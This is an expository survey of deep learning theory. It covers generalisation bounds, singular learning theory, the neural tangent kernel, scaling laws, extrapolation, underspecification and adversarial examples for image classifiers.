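The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, one for each wrong label, and counts near-copies of the combined network. The random network may fit the wrong labels in some other way. If m stays fixed or grows more slowly than n, the bound falls to zero as n grows. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at roughly W times that share over a wide range of n, though it eventually rises with ln n. This resembles tempered overfitting, but the factor W makes the guarantee weak. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is vacuous if even 1% of the labels are wrong.

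These theorems have three limitations in practice. First, nobody can run the sampler on a realistic problem, because the chance that a sampled network fits all the examples falls too quickly as examples are added. Second, the theorems assume that some small network computes the target function. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match the error of the image classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet if such a network existed with about 159,000 parameters, but they could not check whether one does. Third, the bounds increase with the size of the large network, so although the theorems explain why extra width need not do much harm, they don't explain why larger networks often do better.

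### Measuring volume near a solution

A solution's volume also includes settings that almost fit the data. In many dimensions, small differences in width change that volume enormously. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a minimum twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. It also cites tests in which minima found by training on wrong labels had significantly smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

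*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, examines how the volume of low-loss settings shrinks as the allowed loss approaches its minimum. A comment on the essay *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes this question as the core of the theory. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

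The *learning coefficient* λ determines how fast the volume shrinks, and m is a whole number that adds a smaller correction. Three losses with two weights, u and v, both between −1 and 1, show the difference:

| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | One point | 0.0003 | 1 |
| u² | A line | 0.04 | ½ |
| u²v² | Two crossing lines | 0.22 | ½ (with m = 2) |

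The last loss arises when the network uvx has to output zero, which it does if either u or v is zero. The spare units in the copying argument have the same kind of redundancy.

In a standard statistical model with k parameters and a single best setting, λ is k/2, but in a network with many redundant weights it can be much smaller. A Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, the expected excess loss of such a prediction from n examples is close to λ/n when n is large. In this theory λ replaces the parameter count used for simpler models. On this basis, the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that "overparameterised" networks are not really overparameterised.

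Unlike sharpness, λ does not change when a ReLU's weights are rescaled without changing the function. But λ describes the limit as ε approaches zero, so it may be a poor guide at the losses real training reaches. The theorem also assumes that predictions follow volume, which may not hold for gradient descent.

### Guessing against gradient descent

Guess and check is practical for very small training sets. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that it matched the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent. According to the slides for their talk, they used a two-class image classifier with over 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training examples, and drew each weight uniformly at random from −1 to 1. The same network could fit the training examples while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training examples did not guarantee good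 test accuracy.

The comparison grouped networks by their training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. Without this grouping, according to the slides, gradient descent did much better because it found fits with a lower loss. The grouped comparison therefore doesn't show whether a typical random fit is as good as a typical trained network.

Another problem is that the comparison depends on the size of the starting weights, as Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They generated 2,000 networks by gradient descent and 2,000 by guessing, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When gradient descent started from the weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while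 guessing stayed about the same. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny soon after the network fits the examples, and training almost stops while the class boundary is still close to those examples.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three kinds of network, using up to 32 examples. Wider networks did better with gradient descent but, in almost all cases, not with guessing, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and either worse or no better with gradient descent, which suggests that the architecture is the cause. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

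*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that width and depth can have opposite effects on guessing. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements, using a product of random matrices as the model. If the factors are very wide, the entries of the product are almost independent, so matching the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix, and guessing does no better than ignoring the data. Gradient descent still provably succeeds in some of these cases. With many factors, a random product is close to a matrix of rank one, so guessing becomes almost perfect if the true matrix also has rank one. The result for wide factors is consistent with the theorems about copies of small networks, because those bounds also get worse as width grows. It assumes a fixed tolerance for fitting the measurements,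 and a stricter one might help guessing.

Pakman and colleagues extended the comparison to 600 examples without having to wait for lucky guesses. They used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, a random walk through parameter space that becomes less likely to revisit combinations of training and test accuracy it has already seen often. The corrections needed to make the visits even show how common each combination is. Some runs took more than 600 hours. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. These are the results for the smallest network on ten classes, where guessing a label at random would score 10%:

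| Training examples | Digits: typical random fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical random fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Here gradient descent used all the examples at each step. When it used small batches instead, its lead on the digits fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also report that *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), which used larger training sets, often found that typical fits did as well as or better than networks trained by gradient descent, but in one case the typical fits' advantage disappeared in wide networks.

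The shrinking lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between two methods must narrow as both approach 100% accuracy. On the digits, the random fits in the table made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So whether more data removes the need for a good optimiser depends on the task and on how one measures the gap.

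The experiments show that architecture can account for most of the improvement over chance. With 600 digits, a typical random fit is 65 percentage points above chance, and gradient descent adds another 13.5. But that gain halves the number of errors, and in Peleg and Hein's test the optimiser cut errors by nearly four-fifths. The relative contributions of architecture and optimiser change with width, depth, starting weights and the amount of data. None of these experiments tested a large language model, so they don't show how much of such a model's accuracy comes from volume.

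## How far can theory predict a trained network's performance?

It is easier to explain why networks tend to generalise than to predict a particular network's test error. The most accurate predictions from first principles come from replacing the network with a model that is linear in its parameters.

### The neural tangent kernel

Write θ₀ for the random starting parameters. If training moves the parameters only a little, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

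$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here ∇f(x;θ₀) lists the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. These slopes can depend on x in a complicated way, but they stay fixed during training, so they act as the inputs of a linear model. For the network a·ReLU(wx) with a = w = 1 and x = 1, both slopes are 1. Raising both parameters to 1.1 changes the output from 1 to 1.21, while the approximation gives 1.2. Raising them to 2 gives an output of 4, while the approximation gives 3.

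Suppose gradient descent takes one step on an input x′ where the output is too high by e. With the loss ½e², the parameters change by −ηe∇f(x′;θ₀), which changes the output at another input x by −ηe·K(x, x′), where

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

This function is the *neural tangent kernel*, and it measures how much training on one input changes the output at another. In the small network, K(1, 2) is 4, but K(1, −2) is 0 because a negative input leaves the unit inactive. If training continues in very small steps until the linear model fits every example, it ends at

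$$f(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f(X;\theta_0)\big)$$

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. This is kernel regression, and everything in the formula is known before training starts.

The test error also follows without any training. A kernel splits functions into perpendicular patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that sets how fast the model learns it. Each pattern has a learnability Lᵢ between 0 and 1, and n examples provide a total of n to share out:

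$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \sum_i L_i = n, \qquad \text{squared error} \approx \frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\,\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\, v_i^2$$

The middle equation determines κ, and vᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the target. The derivation assumes noiseless labels and treats the patterns' values on random examples as independent Gaussian numbers. Suppose a kernel has ten patterns with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001. With 50 examples, the strong patterns have a learnability of 0.98 and the weak ones 0.04. The expected error is 0.0007 for a target made of one strong pattern of size 1, and 1.19 for one weak pattern of the same size. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1 in either case.

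Simon and colleagues report that calculations of this kind accurately predict the test performance of linearised networks on arbitrary targets. They also cite evidence that language models stay close to this linear regime during fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model.

### Lazy and feature-learning networks

Whether a wide network behaves like the linear model depends on how its output scales with width. Take N hidden units and a scale factor c:

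$$f(x) = c\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i x)$$

Let every wᵢ start at 1, half of the aᵢ at 1 and the other half at −1, so that the output starts at 0. The only training example has input 1 and target 1. With very small steps, gradient descent enlarges both weights of the positive units by some factor and shrinks those of the negative units by the same factor, until the output is 1. The weights then have these sizes:

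| Scale factor c | Number of units | Positive units | Negative units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 100 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1/√N | 10,000 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 1/N | Any | 1.55 | 0.64 |

With the factor 1/√N, each weight has to move less as the network gets wider, because many tiny changes add up. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden units do not change at all and the linear approximation becomes exact, which theorists call the *lazy* regime. With the factor 1/N, each weight must move by an amount that does not depend on the width, so the hidden units' values change too. In this *rich* or *feature-learning* regime, the kernel changes during training, so its starting value no longer determines the result. Huang and Deng describe mean-field theories for this case, which track how the whole population of units evolves rather than individual weights.

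The same choice exists at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three. With a small output multiplier, the weights grew and turned towards the directions of the three target units. With a multiplier 300 times as large, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved.

### How learning features saves data

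The linear model often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. A model that Blake Woodworth and co-authors solved in 2020 shows why. It is linear in its inputs, but each weight is a difference of two squares:

$$f(x) = \sum_i (u_i^2 - v_i^2)\,x_i, \qquad \text{with every } u_i \text{ and } v_i \text{ starting at } \alpha$$

Suppose the correct rule is to copy the first of two inputs, and the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. Starting from α = 10, gradient descent in very small steps ends with weights of about 0.80 and 0.40. This is the solution with the smallest norm, but the second weight should be zero. Starting from α = 0.01, the weights end at 0.995 and 0.010, which is almost the correct rule.

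This happens for the same reason as in deep linear networks. When the weights start small, those on the input with the stronger pull grow much larger than the others before the model fits the example. The model's kernel is 4Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)xᵢxᵢ′, so it initially weights both inputs equally. By the end of training from the small start, it gives the first input about 100 times the weight of the second.

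With many inputs, this greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose a model is trained on 150 examples, each with 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs, only five of which affect the target. Lazy training finds the smallest-norm solution, which on average leaves 85% of the target's variance unexplained. Starting from very small weights instead leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. By a classical result on recovering sparse signals, that solution is almost certainly exactly right here.

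If the target depends equally on all 1,000 inputs, the small start loses this advantage. Feature learning saves data when the target has structure that the changing features can capture. Simon and colleagues cite similar proofs for nonlinear networks whose targets depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, but each proof covers a special case. They know of no general method for solving deep networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters.

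### Scaling laws

For large language models, the most useful predictions come from measurement. A *scaling law* describes how the test loss falls as a model gets more of some resource C, such as data, parameters or computation. Zhao gives the usual form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes, and A and α come from fitting a curve to smaller models. The smaller α is, the more C must grow to reduce the loss. Halving the part of the loss above L∞ takes 8 times as much of the resource if α is 1/3, but about a million times as much if α is 0.05.

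Forecasts from these curves can be very good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its language model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the smaller models must be designed and trained in the same way as the large one. Zhao also cautions that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

The exponents are also hard to estimate precisely, even though the curves are smooth. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained the language model Chinchilla and estimated exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors reconstructed the measurements from a published plot, fitted them again and got about 0.35 and 0.37. Halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes 12 times as much data with the original data exponent, but 6.5 times as much with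 the new one.

A power law can arise when a task consists of many patterns of decreasing importance. Suppose pattern k adds k⁻ᵃ to the loss until the network learns it, which happens at time kᵇ. By time t, the network has learned the first t^(1/b) patterns. For a above 1, the rest add up to roughly

$$\sum_{k > t^{1/b}} k^{-a} \;\approx\; \frac{t^{-(a-1)/b}}{a-1}$$

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives power laws for the loss from a solvable model that learns each pattern suddenly. For example, when a = 1.5 and b = 1, the loss falls like 1/√t, where t is training time. The total loss is smooth only because it adds up many small steps, so we can't tell from a good forecast of the loss when a model will acquire a particular ability.

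*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the scaling exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer.

A rough argument connects these properties to the exponent. If correlations fade like r^(−β) with distance r, and D training tokens are enough to detect correlations as small as about 1/√D, a model can learn to use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If the remaining uncertainty falls like r^(−γ) with the length of the context, the loss above its floor falls like D^(−γ/(2β)). This exponent can be calculated without fitting anything to a trained network. Cagnetta and colleagues report that the prediction closely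 matches results from two kinds of transformer trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their theory covers only the case where data is the limiting resource.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) instead attributes a power law in training time, with an exponent of 1/3, to softmax. Softmax needs ever larger scores to put nearly all the probability on one option. In a two-layer model, this slows learning to the same power law whether the softmax is in the attention-like layer or at the output. Preliminary comparisons with open language models agree with the predicted exponent.

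*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) leaves out training entirely. Its model predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random vectors of limited width. The model's loss follows a power law in the width because word frequencies also follow a power law, and the predicted loss curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text.

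These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since data, training time and width can each be the bottleneck. For the same reason, a match on one kind of curve is weak evidence about the others. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well such simplified models represent language, and proposes training on sequences whose complexity can be reduced step by step, to see when the exponents change. Simon and colleagues regard Cagnetta's result as progress but conclude that no theory yet predicts the exponents reliably across realistic datasets, architectures and optimisers.

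### Errors that cannot affect new predictions

Two theories from 2026 offer explanations for generalisation in networks that do learn features. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) keeps the tangent kernel but lets it change throughout training. It treats the errors on all the training examples as one vector, so each direction in the vector's space is a pattern of errors. The *signal channel* contains the directions in which training reduced the loss, and the *reservoir* contains those in which it did not reduce the loss at all.

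Suppose the training set contains the same photograph twice, once with target 0 and once with target 1. The network gives both copies the same output, so training can move that output to ½ but cannot remove the disagreement between the targets. The two copies' conflicting effects on the parameters cancel, so the disagreement cannot affect any other prediction.

Litman and Guo prove that this holds for the whole reservoir and every possible test input. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so a pattern of errors that never lowered the loss never changed a parameter. The proof assumes a convex loss, very small steps and a network whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, which strictly excludes ReLU. It does not assume that the network is wide or that its kernel stays fixed.

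The exact theorem cannot explain why fitting noisy labels is often harmless. If a network fits every label exactly, no training error remains, so none of its initial error was in the reservoir.

A second theorem addresses noise in the signal channel. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in every batch, so its effect on test predictions grows in proportion to the training time T (the number of steps times the learning rate η). Noise mostly pushes in random directions, and with n examples and batches of size b, its effect is at most of the order of

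$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}}$$

Ignoring constants, this is 1.1 for 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 100 for a real pattern. But the theorem assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by only about 1/n. That is a strong assumption for a network that can memorise individual examples, and the result depends heavily on it.

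For quadratic losses, a third theorem gives a matrix that converts the changes in a network's training outputs into the exact changes in its test outputs, even if the kernel changes a lot. Some such matrix exists whenever the training outputs change, so the theorem is informative only because it builds the matrix from the kernels recorded during training. Since those kernels are known only after the run, the matrix can help explain the run but can't forecast it. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, the calculated changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 16.5%.

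The theory also leads to a training rule that updates a parameter only if the square of its average gradient in a batch of b examples exceeds the variance of that gradient across examples, divided by b − 1. Litman and Guo tested it on a small transformer learning division modulo 97 from a quarter of all cases. Networks often show *grokking* on such tasks, fitting the training examples long before they do well on new ones. With the new rule, the transformer reached 95% accuracy on new cases after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed. The rule raised the model's accuracy at recognising the preferred answer from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results suggest that the rule filters out noise, but they do not confirm the whole theory.

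One commenter on *A Theory of Deep Learning*, Litman's essay about this work, asked why training would put signal and noise in the right places. The commenter called the account "close to circular" if the reservoir is whatever does not affect test predictions. The definition of the reservoir refers only to the training loss, so it is not circular in this way. But it does not ensure that the signal channel contains the patterns that are useful on new data, so the commenter's question remains unanswered.

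Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. A pattern that affects test predictions can make them better or worse, depending on the target. Amir also proved that the training process alone does not, in general, determine whether or when a network will generalise. In one family of examples with fixed features, the delay before generalisation grows without limit, while the rise in accuracy from 0 to 100% becomes almost instantaneous. The squared error barely changes during that rise. Accuracy jumps because the predictions for nearly all the test examples cross the threshold for being counted correct at almost the same time, so a sudden jump does not prove that the network has learned something new.

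### Counting the directions that features use

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, take a different approach and bound the gap between test and training loss by measuring the trained network's hidden layers. For a fully connected network with layers of width d₀, d₁, …, d_L and n training examples, they prove a bound that simplifies to

$$\text{test loss} - \text{training loss} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}}$$

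where the symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithms. The number r_{l−1} is the *effective dimension* of the features entering layer l, which is roughly how many directions they vary in by a meaningful amount. If 1,000 units always rise and fall together, their effective dimension is about 1.

The sum counts the numbers needed to describe what each layer does to its actual inputs. If those inputs vary in only r directions, it takes about r·d_{l−1} numbers to specify the directions and r·d_l to specify where the layer sends them, and the remaining weights hardly matter. For three layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and 50,000 examples, the expression under the root is 0.6 if each layer's inputs vary in five directions and 120 if they vary in all 1,000.

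Like the description-length bounds, this one can distinguish real labels from random ones. The main theorem needs no special assumption about the features, but it depends on how they behave over the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. A second version uses only the training sample, but it requires the important directions in the sample to match those in the distribution closely enough. Li and Xu do not settle how to verify this.

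In their experiments, training reduced the effective dimension, and the bound was often lower for larger networks than for smaller ones. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective dimension close to zero. This may explain why extra parameters need not hurt performance, whereas the volume theorems give bounds that get worse with width. It does not explain why training compresses the features.

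### Is a "learning mechanics" emerging?

Simon and colleagues believe a science is emerging from results like these, and they call it *learning mechanics*. They want it to predict averages and other summary quantities, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They offer five kinds of evidence: models that can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviour that many different networks share.

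Theory has had its clearest practical success in choosing training settings. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. The theory of feature learning at infinite width led to scaling rules called the *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP. In tests on transformers of different widths, the best learning rate under these rules stayed nearly constant, so engineers can tune it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

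Their evidence for shared behaviour includes image generators with different architectures that produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text also seem to represent information in increasingly similar ways as they improve. However, a 2026 study they cite found that this second result depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

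Many of these successes rest on the idea that a real network is a rough approximation of an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the *discretisation hypothesis*. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size, beyond saving resources, that could not be obtained in any other way. Their ten open questions include how to predict scaling exponents in advance, whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity, and how to define a feature.

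Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, finds the case for some such theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. In Chan's view, learning mechanics has mostly explained results that were already known. The main exception is the rules for scaling learning rates, which Chan thinks simple toy models or experiments could also have produced. Chan's larger objection is that the programme makes theory less ambitious, because it does not try to find out which algorithm a particular network has learned. Even complete success would therefore, in Chan's view, fall short of the scientific theory of deep learning that its supporters announce.

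Simon and colleagues accept this limit but think a theory of basic building blocks can be useful long before it explains a whole language model. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and argue that each field needs the other.

Chan partly revised this view within days, after reading more about infinite-width networks. The scaling rules had come out of years of cumulative work whose predictions experiments had confirmed, and were not one researcher's work alone, as Chan had assumed. Chan still thinks it is far from established that any theory will explain why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn.

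## How does a network behave on inputs unlike its training data?

Most results about generalisation concern new data from the same source as the training data. For other inputs, the training examples place few constraints on the network's output. ReLU(x), x and |x| agree for all positive x, so a network trained only on positive numbers could compute any of them. At x = −5, they give 0, −5 and 5. A bias towards simple functions narrows the choice but does not guarantee the right one.

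### Straight lines beyond the data

The outermost pieces of the function a ReLU network computes are straight, so the network cannot follow a curve such as x² forever. Suppose a network has learned x² almost perfectly between −1 and 1, and continues past x = 1 at the curve's slope there, 2. At x = 10 it outputs 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, but the right answer is 100.

A large enough network could follow x² as far as 10 or 1,000 before its last fold, so the architecture does not force the line to start so soon. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that gradient descent does not find such a network from data near zero. The theorem covers networks with one very wide hidden layer in the lazy regime. Along a ray from the origin, the slope at distance t differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by t.

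Researchers trained ordinary networks on squares, cosines and other simple functions, and found that the predictions became nearly straight almost immediately outside the training region. They fitted straight lines to the predictions along random directions, starting at the edge of that region. In more than 96% of cases, the fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. For comparison, a straight line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 would have an R² of about 0.96.

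Networks extrapolate linear functions more easily, but the training data must cover every direction. With two inputs, four examples are enough in theory, such as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or kept some inputs positive, the errors outside the training region were much larger. They compare such restricted data to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

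Building the right nonlinear step into the network also helps. One way to find the shortest route between two points is to add the length of each link to the distance so far, and repeatedly keep the smallest total. Networks with a built-in minimum only had to learn the addition, which is linear, and they worked on larger graphs than those in training. Networks that took a sum instead of a minimum did much worse. However, the designer has to know part of the solution to build in the right step. How well transformers handle inputs longer than those in training also depends on a design choice, the positional encoding.

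### Almost every new image is outside the convex hull

People often think of prediction between known points as safe, and prediction beyond them as risky. With several inputs, the usual way to make this precise is the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside as extrapolation. (This is a different sense of "interpolate" from fitting every training example exactly.)

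Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. For random points in a d-dimensional ball, a theorem from 1988 puts the number of examples needed at about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

That is about 10¹³ for 100 dimensions and 10⁴⁵⁹ for the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image.

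If each of the 3,072 coordinates is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1, a new point is about √3072 ≈ 55 from the origin. Measured along the line from the origin to that point, 50,000 training points almost certainly all lie between −6 and 6, because their directions are unrelated to it. The new point lies at 55 on the same line, so it can't be an average of the training points.

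Real images are far from random, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested them. They took 512 internal values for each image from a classifier trained on ImageNet. When they used only ten of these values, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the convex hull of about a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 values and to 1% with 30.

Classifiers do well on these test images, so extrapolation in this sense does not imply poor accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation. The definition also doesn't account for how close a new point is to the training points. If the training data are 1,000 points on a circle, any other point on the circle is outside their convex hull, even if it is midway between two close neighbours.

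Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the last hidden layer's activity occupies a curved space of few dimensions. In that space's own coordinates, most test points lie inside the convex hull of the training data. But he also found that being inside the hull did not seem to be what determined accuracy. The hull is therefore a poor guide to where a network will fail, and a change in the source of the data is a more useful warning.

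### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Networks with the same test accuracy can respond differently to inputs unlike their training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

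One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days a person is infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The settings β = 0.2, D = 10 and β = 1.1, D = 1 both give a rate of 0.1, so early data cannot distinguish them. In a population of a million, however, about 153,000 people are infected at the peak with the first setting and 4,300 with the second.

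D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on another image collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

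| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The altered images are harder, so average accuracy fell. Accuracy also varied more between copies because they had learned different functions, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how well it would do on the altered ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 with similar total scores on ObjectNet still gave different answers for 51% of its images, compared with 16% of the ordinary images.

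Medical classifiers can also be underspecified, which means that a good model may exist and score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. The performance of ten models trained by the same procedure to detect eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Underspecification differs from a misleading clue in the data, such as the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions. If the ink predicts the diagnosis in training, the procedure favours models that rely on it. Because underspecified models can score equally well and still behave differently on new inputs, developers have to test for the behaviour they need as well as for accuracy.

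### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributed this weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Take a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the sum by about 0.06, because most of the effects cancel. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up to 3.07. For a network, the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input takes the place of the weights, and the attack adds

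$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where ε limits the change to each pixel. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The explanation for why the attack works is incomplete because it assumes that the original and altered images lie on the same linear piece of the function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the function bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The gradient can still be a good guide to how to alter the image, even if the function is not linear.

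In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples arise from *non-robust features* in the data. These are patterns that predict an image's class well, but that people do not notice and small changes can reverse. To test this, they altered images so that a network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. A picture that people still saw as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures classified ordinary images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

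That is strong evidence that some adversarial examples use real patterns, but it does not show that all do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use real patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. This idea fits the results of D'Amour and colleagues, who studied a simplified model with random hidden units and found small input shifts that tripled one network's error but hardly affected another with the same test error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general, since useful features should also help a network learn good internal representations.

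Superposition is another possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps slightly with those of 40 others, so that each adds a tenth of its value to the feature's reading. Normally only a few are active, and a bias of −0.5 cancels their combined effect. An attacker who raises all 40 by 0.2 adds 0.8 to the reading, which is more than the bias can cancel. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how such errors can build up from layer to layer. Experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

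*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found adversarial examples among natural-looking images too. This is evidence against the idea that networks fail on adversarial examples only because they had no training on images unlike natural ones. The paper concludes that researchers still have no agreed explanation and no strong defence that works in general.

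### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Accurate predictions do not show that a network has learned the rule that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

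They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, a program searched for a short formula that matched the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance.

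As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The method predicted each force from the two most similar cases, and the program recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

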